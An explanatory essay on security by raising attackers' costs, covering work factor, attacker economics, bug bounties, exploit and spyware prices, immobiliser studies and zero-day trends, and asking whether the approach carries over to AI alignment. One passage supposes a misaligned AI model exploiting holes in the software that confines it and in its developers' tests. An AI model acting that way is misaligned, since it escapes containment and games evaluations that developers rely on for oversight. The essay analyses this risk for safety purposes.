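# Security by raising the attacker's cost, and whether it carries over to AI alignment

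## What does it mean to secure a system by raising the attacker's cost?

Cost-based security means accepting that a computer system has holes and relying on the cost of exploiting them to keep attackers away. Makers of heavily attacked software, especially web browsers, have defended their products this way for years. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that the industry had long and quietly regarded zero exploits as an unrealistic goal. It aimed instead to make exploits "so expensive that only actors with functionally unlimited budgets can afford them". The high price also gave even those actors a reason to save an exploit for important targets, because each use may expose it and let defenders close the hole. Holley hoped to move beyond this approach. An AI model had just helped his team find 271 vulnerabilities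 in Firefox, and he argued that the defects in such software are finite.

A vulnerability, or hole, is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its rules forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to reach an attacker's goal. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. For example, a flaw that only crashes a browser is of little use to a thief until somebody works out how to use the crash to take control of the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, or an exploit for such a vulnerability. It is called that because they have had zero days to prepare a fix.

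A mitigation is a defence that leaves a vulnerability in place but makes it harder to exploit. The stack canary is an old example. Many attacks work by writing too much data into a program's memory, so that the excess overwrites the address the program will jump to next. A canary is a secret value that the program keeps just in front of that address and checks before jumping. An attacker who overwrites the address will normally change the canary too, and the program halts. The vulnerability remains, but the attacker now has to learn the secret value or find a way round it, which takes more work and often a second vulnerability. Google (2024) describes a generation of such defences, which came after an earlier period of patching vulnerabilities as they were found, and says they "raised the costs of crafting exploits". Mitigations also impose a recurring cost on products and the teams that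 build them.

Firefox combines several such defences. It runs each website in a separate process inside a sandbox, which limits what the process can touch on the rest of the computer. An attacker who exploits a bug in the code that draws web pages therefore controls only the sandboxed process, and needs another bug, in the sandbox itself, to get out. Mozilla concedes that no layer is bulletproof, but together the layers make the attacker pay for two vulnerabilities instead of one, and for the work of combining them.

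Whether an attack costs enough to make the system secure depends on the attacker. A realistic attacker is one with the budget, skill and motive that the defender has decided to plan for, and the defender can misjudge which attackers to plan for.

### From safes to software

The idea is much older than computers. In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, a survey of the locksmith's trade, Blaze (2004) points out that nobody in the trade thinks a safe is impenetrable. A good safe differs from a poor one in how long it takes to open, which Blaze calls "the essence of the compromise," and in what resources the burglar needs and what evidence the break-in leaves behind.

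Testing bodies measure that time. The best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, are for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The class names in its safe standard combine the minutes with the kind of tools (UL, 2009): TL-15 for a safe that resists ordinary tools, TRTL-30 for one that also resists cutting torches, and TXTL-60X6 for one that also resists explosives and whose whole body, not only its door, has to withstand the test. Those times look short because the testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market. The US government's own ratings against forced attack are for either ten minutes or zero, but according to Blaze, opening a zero-minute container in the field may take an hour or more and attract a good deal of attention. A buyer can compare the rating with the time it takes someone to respond to an alarm.

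Any such figure holds only for the tools that the testers knew about. For example, a lock with 100 marks on its dial and a three-number combination appears to offer a million possibilities, though mechanical tolerances can cut the number of distinct combinations to about 51,200. That is still too many for a burglar to try by hand, but a commercially available robot, little more than a motor and a simple controller, can search most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

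Computer scientists borrowed the principle from physical security in the 1970s, with some reluctance. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it the work factor and described it as comparing the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing a guess at a terminal every ten seconds would need about 53 days nonstop to try them all, so the password might be adequate against them. It would be nearly worthless against someone with a large computer that tests a million passwords a second, because trying them all would take less than half a second.

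Saltzer and Schroeder nevertheless held that the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. The number of possible passwords can be counted, but systematic trial can't defeat many other protections, because logically no sequence of permitted steps gets past them. An intruder must instead wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably say how long that will take. Richard Smith (2012) reviewed the 1975 principles and found that most analysts had come to accept work factor and apply it to a wider range of attacks. He also noted that the calculations for different kinds of vulnerability often can't be compared. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a weak server both involve trial and error, but the effort is of a different kind.

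Money offers one way to compare them. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed that the strength of a system is its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already estimated what an adversary would spend to crack a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known technique. Schechter wanted a similar measure for ordinary software, and thought a firm could obtain it by offering rewards for vulnerabilities. Because the definition says "anyone", a system has a low cost to break if even one person can break it cheaply, by skill or by luck, and is willing to sell the result, even if most people would have to spend a fortune. But the definition covers only attackers who exist ("Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do"), and their budgets are limited.

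### The attacker's calculation

Schechter's example of the measure is a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000. One might judge it strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary who is after money. A footnote adds that this holds only if the adversary cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

To see why the footnote matters so much, it helps to split the attacker's costs in two. The fixed cost, F, is what an attacker pays once to develop the attack. The marginal cost, m, is what each further target adds. Let n be the number of targets, v the value that each yields if the attack on it succeeds, s the chance of success, and d the expected penalty per target, meaning the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. The attack pays when

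n(sv − m − d) > F

In Schechter's example, F is $1,000 and v is $100. Suppose for simplicity that the attack always works (s = 1), that further targets cost nothing (m = 0) and that nobody is punished (d = 0). An attacker who commits one theft then loses $900. After ten thefts he breaks even, and each further theft earns him $100.

The formula also shows that the effect of a defense depends on which term it changes. If the attack works only half the time, the attacker needs 21 targets instead of 11. If the fixed cost doubles to $2,000, he again needs 21. Either change makes the attack unprofitable for a thief who can reach only a dozen targets, but not for one who can reach a million. Raising the recurring costs, m and d, can stop both thieves. Once m and d total $100 per target, each theft earns nothing, and no number of targets will pay back the fixed cost.

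An attack on software usually has many potential targets, because thousands of organisations run identical copies of the same program. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) concludes that an organisation cannot call itself safe just because breaking its mail server would cost more than its own data is worth. The thief counts what he could take from everyone who runs that mail server, so he may still find the attack worthwhile and rob the organisation along with the others.

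In their model, which builds on Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, the risk of discovery limits the list. A serial thief uses the same exploit on one victim after another, and each theft carries a chance q that defenders will discover the method and patch the hole. The exploit therefore lasts for 1/q thefts on average and, ignoring marginal cost, is worth (sv − d)/q. Suppose again that each theft yields $100, with certain success and no punishment. If each theft has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit, the thief can expect 20 thefts and $2,000, twice what the exploit cost him. At 10%, he can expect ten thefts and $1,000, which only covers the cost of the exploit. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the exploit's value, even if no thief is ever caught. This arithmetic underlies Holley's remark that attackers hesitate to burn an expensive exploit.

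A parallel thief automates the attack to hit many targets at once, before anyone can write a patch. But he then cannot tailor the attack to each victim, has to rely on fixed assumptions about everyone's defences, and causes many break-ins, which are harder to hide than one. Schechter and Smith assume that if any one target detects the thief, he may lose the loot from all of them. If each target holds $100 and adds one percentage point to that risk, his expected takings peak at $2,500, when he attacks 50 targets and has an even chance of keeping $5,000. At two points per target, the peak falls to $1,250, at 25 targets. At three points, it is about $833, so an exploit that costs $1,000 to develop is no longer worthwhile. A thief who has evaded one defence can evade identical ones at almost no extra risk, so Schechter and Smith recommend varying defences and sharing information about attacks.

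This analysis describes an attacker who wants money and will not attack at an expected loss, and Schechter and Smith acknowledged its limits. A terrorist gains from the damage itself, even if there is no loot, and probably fears punishment less. A competitor of the victim profits from that particular firm's losses. An insider typically commits a single crime against a single target, so the defender can compare the loot directly with the cost to break, but the insider's access and knowledge lower that cost. The inequality can accommodate such people if v stands for whatever the attacker wants and the costs for whatever he would rather avoid, but those quantities are much harder to estimate than the price of stolen card numbers.

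### Why defenders settle for this

Removing every hole would be better, but security is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a negative requirement. The system must prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does means showing that every possible threat has been considered. In 1975 they reported that every exercise in which testers tried to penetrate a general-purpose system had succeeded, and that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". Finding the flaws afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker needs only one hole that the defender has overlooked.

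Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, illustrated this with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a large product with a million bugs, each so rare that it turns up once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break in, has 1,000 hours a year to look for bugs, and Brian, who defends the system, has ten million. After a year, Paddy has found one bug. Anderson credits Brian with finding 100,000, which gives him a one-in-ten chance of having found Paddy's. The rates Anderson assumed actually produce about 10,000 bugs and a one-in-a-hundred chance, which makes his argument stronger. Brian has almost certainly missed the bug Paddy found, despite spending 10,000 times as many hours looking.

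Anderson considered some ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but together they still put in only a hundredth of Brian's hours. A single change, such as a new compiler that prevents a common type of memory error, may remove a whole class of bugs. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon because it would make work harder for the developers whom software platforms need to attract. Mozilla faced a similar limit two decades later. It helped build Rust, a programming language that rules out certain very common classes of vulnerability, but it could not stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

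The security engineer Alex Gaynor argued in *The worst truism in information security* (2018) that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it pays. He rejected the common saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. If it were true, no system of any size would be secure and there would be little point in trying. Sandboxes help because they force an attacker to chain several vulnerabilities together, and storing passwords in scrambled form helps because it makes a successful theft less valuable. Monitoring means that the intruder also has to avoid every mistake, since a single one may reveal him.

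Gaynor is right about what a hole is worth, and Anderson is right about how easily one escapes notice. The cost of using a hole matters so much only because defenders cannot find every one. But Gaynor also saw a danger in his own position. A team that underestimates its attackers, or overestimates its ability to detect them, can reason carefully and still wrongly conclude that its system is secure enough. He added that developers tend to overrate how hard their mitigations are to bypass. A sound calculation that assumes amateur attackers is useless if the attacker is a state intelligence service.

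Thieves, terrorists and intelligence services all have money and time to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* treats the danger more generally. A component that would never fail on random inputs may fail when an intelligent adversary searches for the rare input that breaks it. One character explains that the adversary matters less than the optimisation, the presence of some force that selects strongly for particular outcomes and so drives a system into unexpected states.

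A misaligned AI model, one that pursues ends or uses means its developers did not intend, could be such a force. It might exploit holes in the software that confines it and in the tests its developers use to judge it. Browser makers have left some holes open and relied on the cost of exploiting them. Can AI developers do the same when the exploiter is the model itself, which is cheap to run and need not tire or give up?

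## How is an attacker's cost measured?

One can measure an attacker's cost by counting the computer operations an attack requires, or estimate it from the rewards software makers pay for vulnerabilities or from the market prices of exploits. Counting operations is the most exact method, but it works for the fewest systems.

### Counting operations

A cipher has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. Against a well-designed cipher, an attacker can do little better than try every key, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. Some systems need longer keys because attackers know shortcuts. For example, cryptographers commonly estimate that RSA, a widely used public-key method, needs a 3,072-bit key for 128 bits of security.

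DES, the US government's encryption standard from the 1970s, shows how key length determines the money and time an attack takes. Its 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes about nine days, and finding the right one takes just under five on average. The machine won a public contest in 56 hours, about half the average time. It would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ years on average to find a 128-bit key. A trillion dollars' worth of such machines would still need about 15 trillion years.

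Defenders can also raise the price of each operation, as websites do when they store passwords. A careful site keeps only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file has to guess a password, hash the guess and compare the results. An eight-letter lowercase password has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. If the thief can rent hardware that computes ten billion hashes a second for $1 an hour, he can try them all in 21 seconds for less than a cent. If the site instead runs the hash 100,000 times in succession, the same search takes 24 days and costs about $580. In bits, the work rises from about 38 to 54. The site also has to repeat the hash at every login, but that takes a fraction of a second. The $580 assumes a random password, but people tend to choose predictable ones, which thieves try first.

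Slow hashing works best with a salt, a random value that the site stores beside each password and mixes into the hash. Without salts, the thief can hash each guess once and compare the result with every account in the file, whereas salts make him pay the $580 again for each account.

Even in cryptography, the standard definitions of security count only the cost of running an attack and ignore the cost of finding it, as Bernstein and Lange point out in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*. Under those definitions AES, the cipher that replaced DES, has considerably less than 128 bits of security, because a fast attack exists that relies on an enormous table of precomputed results. Nobody could feasibly compute the table, so Bernstein and Lange think users have nothing to worry about and recommend changing the definitions. For ordinary software, ignoring the cost of finding an attack would make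 the measurement worthless, since an exploit that took months to develop may run in a second.

### Paying for vulnerabilities

Schechter proposed to measure the cost of finding a vulnerability by offering to buy one. Suppose a firm wants to show that its mail server costs at least $10,000 to break. It offers $10,000 for each previously unreported vulnerability, repairs every one it buys and keeps the offer open. Once the reports stop, the firm can claim that breaking the server costs at least $10,000, because anyone who expected to find another vulnerability for less could have profited by reporting it.

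That inference assumes that people with the right skills know about the offer, trust the firm to pay, and want the money more than whatever the exploit would get them. It also assumes that the firm repairs everything it buys. Schechter also considered a tester who sells the same exploit to several criminals, each at a price below the reward. Any of those buyers could then report the exploit and collect the reward, so he thought the firm should accept anonymous reports.

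The firm can set an upper bound on the cost to break a rival's product by buying one exploit. It offers a reward for the first working exploit, and somebody sells it one for $4,000. Schechter reasons that a criminal could have bought it for the same sum, so the rival's cost to break is no more than $4,000 and probably less. This assumes the seller would have dealt with a criminal, which many security researchers would refuse to do. The bound also stops holding once the rival fixes the vulnerability.

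A firm that sets its reward too high will overpay for many holes, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. The tester who can find a hole most cheaply cannot wait for the highest reward, because the tester with the next lowest cost may claim the reward first. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* treats this arrangement as an auction and uses auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to manipulate.

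The lower bound depends on why reports stop, and AI has made that harder to tell. In August 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Apple capped the number of open reports per researcher because amateurs were submitting bugs that AI tools had hallucinated. The security startup Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. One bug gave an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario had reached its limit and could not report it until Apple got in touch. The Israeli news site Srugim's *בעקבות עלייה במספר הדיווחים* reported that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd had also quadrupled within weeks, and that most were irrelevant. It also reported that the open-source project curl had suspended its bounty.

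### What exploits sell for

Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who develop them and resell them, mostly to governments. Some publish what they will pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects their lists, together with court records, leaked invoices and press reports. AI agents did much of the compiling and some of the dates conflict, so the figures are a better guide to the scale of prices than to small differences. These are the top sums that two brokers, Zerodium and Crowdfense, advertised for exploits that take over a phone or browser:

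| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome browser | $80,000 | $500,000 | $3 million |

Part of the rise may reflect a harder product. The 2019 phone prices were for attacks that work without the victim clicking on anything.

Most known sales are much smaller. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way into one locked iPhone. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero for $1.3 million, about $162,500 each. The $20 million that Operation Zero advertised in 2023 was for a complete takeover of a phone, and the average price of eight stolen exploits doesn't show what such a takeover would sell for. The compilation nevertheless compares the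 two figures and concludes that the offer was more than 120 times what the broker paid. Its broader estimate, that brokers usually pay 30–70% of their advertised ceilings, is probably more useful.

Software makers' bounties have risen too. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in 2025, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, and by August 2026 bonuses could take it above $5 million. However, Apple and Crowdfense are buying different things, because Apple wants to fix the vulnerability and Crowdfense's customers want it to stay open and secret.

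Spyware firms sell ready-made access to a target's phone. An executive of the Israeli firm NSO Group testified about its prices in WhatsApp's lawsuit against the firm, which went to a jury in 2025. The Jerusalem Post and TimesLIVE (2025) both reported her testimony that European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million between 2018 and 2020 to hack 15 devices at a time. The ability to hack phones outside the customer's own country cost another $1 million or $2 million. The standard price works out to about $467,000 per slot rather than per phone, since a customer may use a slot for one phone after another. Another NSO executive testified that the firm had broken into thousands of devices in those years.

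Known exploit prices from 2026 don't show a general fall, even though AI tools had become much better at finding vulnerabilities. That August, *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (CNews, 2026) reported that BI.ZONE, a Russian security firm that follows underground markets, had found prices steady. Exploits for known holes in web applications sold for $500 to $10,000, while zero-days for corporate equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. BI.ZONE said prices had held because AI tools could not yet write a working exploit from start to finish, so attackers still had to buy from specialists. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* says that brokers' prices are rising despite better tools, because each new tool leaves a fresh set of harder bugs that remain scarce. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

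In May 2026, Google raised its top bounty to $1.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). The reward is for an attack that takes lasting control of the security chip in its Pixel phones without any action by the user. At the same time, Google dropped the bonuses for some simpler browser exploits and said it was prioritizing kinds of vulnerability that AI tools find harder to detect. This suggests AI has made easier-to-find vulnerabilities less valuable to Google, although Google sets the price of its bounties itself.

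AI may also affect how long an exploit stays useful. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models examine so heavily that a buyer has to expect the exploit to be short-lived. Other things being equal, a buyer should pay less for such an exploit. But buyers would also need to replace exploits more often, which could push prices up, and d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between oversupply and shortage.

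### From prices to costs

The price of an exploit does not show what it cost to develop. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price. Its value is what a particular buyer expects to gain from it, minus the costs of finding it, turning it into an exploit and keeping it working, and minus the risk that it will be exposed or expire. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described trying to sell a Linux exploit. One American agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and finally paid $50,000 without that condition. Miller's costs were the same whichever offer he took. Williams had no development costs, because he stole exploits rather than developing them.

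AI can widen the gap between an attack's price and the cost of building it. In October 2026, the security firm XBOW took six days to build a working attack on Chrome from three bugs, with the help of a publicly available OpenAI model. The $250,000 figure in The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) matches Google's maximum basic reward for such an attack and is not what XBOW spent.

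By Schechter's logic, prices can still bound an attacker's cost. The price of a completed sale is an upper bound for any attacker who could buy from the same seller. A standing offer that nobody accepts would be evidence for a lower bound. But brokers rarely announce whether anyone has accepted, so an outsider who sees a $5 million offer cannot tell whether exploits are that hard to find or the broker buys one every month.

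The cost of a first break-in can overstate the cost of a second, so a potential second victim should look at the marginal cost. Suppose two companies run the same software, and the first holds data worth $2 million to a thief while the second holds data worth $50,000. Breaking into the first costs $400,000, and breaking into both costs $404,000. Once the thief has decided to rob the first company, adding the second costs him $4,000 and earns him $50,000. The second company might wrongly feel safe if it compared its $50,000 with the $400,000 cost of the first break-in or the average of $202,000 per target.

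NSO's prices followed the same pattern. In a price list that leaked in 2016, which *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* reproduces, NSO charged a $500,000 installation fee and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones. Including the fee, those ten cost $115,000 each. Another ten cost $15,000 each, and a hundred more cost $8,000 each. NSO's own marginal costs may have been lower than these prices.

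Cryptographers largely avoid the problem by making the first break infeasible. If no one can carry out the 2¹²⁸ operations it requires, it doesn't matter how little work a second victim would take. Software makers can't do the same, because they have no such count of the operations an attack requires.

Defenders estimate an attacker's cost from the record of people who have tried to break the system. If no capable person has been paid to attack a system, the cost of breaking it is unmeasured, however long it has run without trouble. The absence of known holes may mean that they are expensive to find, or that nobody has looked.

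Herley (2016) describes the opposite error in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A successful attack can prove a system insecure, but no observation can prove it secure, so nobody can refute the claim that a system is insecure. If an expert says that a six-character password will be guessed but gives no date, years without incident don't contradict the claim. Herley had used such a password at a large online retailer for fifteen years. Nobody can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary either, because that would require proving that a system is secure without it. New attacks can therefore add to the list of defences considered necessary, but no evidence can remove any from it.

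The same asymmetry affects the choice of a realistic attacker. A defender may learn from a successful attack that they underestimated what attackers can do, but no comparable event corrects an overestimate, so the defender may go on paying for unnecessary protection indefinitely.

A claim like Schechter's, that a system costs at least $10,000 to break, does better by this standard because a single cheaper exploit would refute it. A cracking program can likewise test whether one password withstands more guesses than another. But Herley insists that withstanding more guesses doesn't show that the password's owner will suffer fewer thefts, since the thief may never try to guess it or may find an easier way in. To test whether the stronger password reduces theft, a defender has to state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference, then compare the outcomes of people who use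 it with those of people who don't.

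## Does raising the cost keep attackers away, and under what conditions?

Raising the cost keeps away many attackers who want money, because they can usually find something easier to do, though sometimes that means attacking a less protected victim. It works less well against attackers who want a particular target and have the resources to keep trying. Much of the evidence comes from records of attacks on computers. A European rule about car security also allows the kind of comparison Herley asks for, between people who had a defence and people who did not.

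### Why attackers ignore most holes

Most internet users neglect most security advice, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by noting that an attacker who targets people in bulk must make a profit on average over everyone he attacks. A trick that works on only a few people is therefore of little use to him. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the dog names of a million people would cost far more than the information is worth.

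Suppose one person in 10,000 has such an account, that it yields $1,000, and that learning the dog's name and trying it takes $50 worth of the thief's time. In the attacker's calculation above, s is 1/10,000, v is $1,000 and m is $50. The expected gain from a random target is ten cents, so the thief loses an average of $49.90 per target, and attacking more people increases the total loss.

To break even, the thief needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, so he has to pick out likely victims in advance. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates that if a fraction d of the population is worth attacking and a fraction T of attempts has to succeed, he needs a visible sign that is about T/d times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Here T/d is 500. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it, even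 though doctors have had decades and millions of cases to learn from. In the earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concluded that only a tiny fraction of users will ever see an attack that takes individual effort.

Thieves can avoid this problem by using attacks that need almost no effort per victim, such as phishing emails and viruses. But few kinds of attack work that way, and a message to millions of people also reaches defenders. Herley adds that getting into an account is much easier than getting money out of it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. Even a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

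Those figures predate the growth of ransomware into a large business. A ransomware gang locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, so it doesn't need to find a buyer for what it has stolen or get a transfer past a bank. The difficulty of turning access into money probably protects fewer people now than when Herley wrote.

Attackers are also selective about which vulnerabilities they use. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier findings that the risk to web users came from about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. That count is more than ten years old and covers mass attacks rather than targeted ones, so it is a poor guide to the share that attackers exploit today.

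Allodi and his colleagues explain the pattern with a model of an attacker who won't develop a new exploit while an old one still earns enough. If he might reach N machines, his exploit opens a fraction θ of them, and owners patch them at rate λ, then Nθe^(−λt) machines are still open to him after time t. By one estimate, owners may take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable machines, so an exploit that opens a million machines on the first day would still open at least 100,000 half a year later. Keeping the old exploit going costs very little, whereas a new one has a large fixed cost. A new exploit for the same version of the same program also opens the same machines, so it adds almost nothing until the old one stops working.

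To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records that the security firm Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. They paired attacks on the same computer and found that, for every type of software, the second attack most often used the same vulnerability as the first. The second attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability only after about 800 days, and about a fifth of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier analysis of Symantec's records, similarly found that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

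In one exception to the pattern, attackers used two different vulnerabilities in the same version of Internet Explorer, though the model predicted that they would use only one. Allodi and his colleagues examined the code and found that the second exploit was essentially the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed. It had taken almost no effort to write, so the exception fits the explanation.

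The data do not prove that cost is what restrains attackers. The results for server software were mixed, and the model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. Allodi and his colleagues acknowledge that there may simply be too few people with the skill to write exploits, although they think the busy underground market makes this unlikely. They also note that attackers in the model show restraint only because new exploits have a price. If that price falls to zero, the model describes an all-powerful attacker who can use any vulnerability at any time. Herley similarly finds that every vulnerability matters if attacks cost nothing or the attacker's gain is unlimited. This is why it matters so much whether AI makes exploits cheap.

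### A rule that made cars harder to steal

The European Union came close to running an experiment on car theft, which nobody did for attacks on Symantec's customers. It required an electronic immobiliser in every new passenger car sold from October 1998, but not in cars already on the road. The device blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by hot-wiring it. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

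Comparisons of protected and unprotected property usually mislead, because people at the greatest risk may also buy the most protection. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) studies a case where protection depended on when the car was built. It uses Dutch records of all cars stolen between 1995 and 2008 to compare cars from before and after immobilisers became standard within each of 24 popular models, adjusting for the car's age and the general trend in theft. It estimates that a standard immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72%.

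Some thieves turned to older cars. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that theft of cars without an immobiliser rose by 26%, though that figure is imprecise. They found no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles. Their working paper put the net reduction in car theft at about half, and the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowered it to 40%. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all.

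Thieves who still wanted newer cars had to steal the key from a house or a changing room, or haul the car away on a truck. Either method took time and risked arrest on every theft, so the immobiliser raised the marginal cost of stealing a car. After about ten years, thieves found a way to reprogram the car's electronics so that the engine would start without the original key. This required preparation and technical knowledge, which still shut out occasional thieves, but a professional who had learned the method could use it repeatedly.

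Farrell, a criminologist, credits immobilisers with three decades of falling vehicle theft in the United States as well. But Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that twenty years after immobilisers came on the market, only about a third of the cars on American roads had one, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands. Immobilisers therefore seem unlikely to account for all of the early decline.

### Where attackers went instead

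The thieves who turned to older cars had fewer to choose from each year, as owners scrapped them. Criminals who used counterfeit payment cards had a much better alternative. Chips make cards hard to counterfeit, and after British banks introduced them in the 2000s, criminals found it harder to use fake cards in British shops. American banks followed about a decade later, with a similar effect. But a chip does nothing when a customer types a card number into a website, and in both countries criminals turned increasingly to online purchases. Online shopping was growing quickly at the time, which gave criminals more opportunities but also means that some of the online fraud would have happened without chip cards.

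A defence can also fail because an easy method of attack becomes widely known. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilisers when most other manufacturers fitted them. In the early 2020s, videos on social media showed how to pull the cover off the steering column and turn the ignition with the end of a USB cable. Thefts of the affected models rose sharply in many American cities, and many of the thieves were teenagers joyriding. The cars had been just as easy to steal for years, but most potential thieves had not known how, and the videos removed the effort of finding out.

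Attackers with state budgets are a different problem, because they can afford the high prices of exploits. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's latest annual count of zero-days that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Google counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. The annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, well above the level before 2021.

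Google linked 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to particular kinds of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. It attributed 18 of those to companies that sell spyware or their customers, which for the first time was more than it attributed to traditional state espionage groups. Groups linked to China exploited at least ten, twice as many as in 2024. Financially motivated criminals exploited nine, close to their record of ten in 2023. So high costs have not driven away well-funded attackers, or entirely stopped criminals from using zero-days.

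Hardening seems to have changed what attackers target. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, the lowest share Google has recorded, and Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works. Business software and equipment accounted for 48%, the highest share so far. About half of those vulnerabilities were in security and networking products, where the flaws were often elementary, such as failing to check user input. Attackers can exploit such flaws reliably without the intricate memory attacks that a modern browser requires.

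The same thing happened on a smaller scale within browsers. In all the 2025 sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed, the attackers went through the operating system or the software that runs the graphics chip, rather than using a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

The annual count of zero-days is a poor measure of how well defenders are doing, because better defences can raise it. Zero-days in phones rose from nine to 15 in 2025, partly because some attacks now needed three or more vulnerabilities where one or two might once have been enough. The count can also fall because attackers have become better at hiding, which Charrier and colleagues suspect explains part of the decline in browser attacks.

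### Five conditions

Computer scientist Butler Lampson wrote in *Computer Security in the Real World Slides* that people want the same degree of security from computers that they have in the rest of life, where it depends on "value, locks, and police". The locks have to be good enough to prevent most break-ins, and the police good enough that burglary doesn't pay, with as little interference in daily life as possible. Mathematician Andrew Odlyzko likewise observed in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security* that people have managed to live without perfect security, both in the physical world and on their computers.

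Neither of them thought that locks work alone. Taken together with the evidence on what attackers do, their arguments suggest five conditions under which a defender can leave holes open and rely on cost:

1. The attacker pays for the search.
2. The attacker has better uses for the money and time.
3. Failed or detected attempts cost the attacker something, through arrest or the loss of an exploit.
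4. Losses are bounded and recoverable.
5. Defenders see attacks and learn from them.

The attackers in Symantec's records had to develop each new exploit or pay someone who had, and most of them kept using old ones for years. The people who stole Kias and Hyundais did not have to find an exploit, because someone else had already found one and published it. Sharing among professionals has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Charrier and colleagues think that China-linked espionage groups have become better at passing exploits to one another, so that several groups can attack for little more than one group's fixed cost. A defender may correctly measure how hard an exploit is to find, but most attackers may never have to find one themselves.

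Whether a defence keeps attackers away depends on whether they need a particular target and on what else they could do. When immobilisers made cars harder to steal, some Dutch thieves took older cars and others apparently gave up car theft. A spyware company whose customer wants to read one journalist's messages can't switch to somebody else's phone. When phone makers strengthened their defences, spyware companies looked for new ways round them, and some attackers chained more vulnerabilities together. Everyone benefits from a defence if the attacker's best alternative is an honest job, but if it is stealing the neighbour's car, the defence may do little more than shift the theft to the neighbour.

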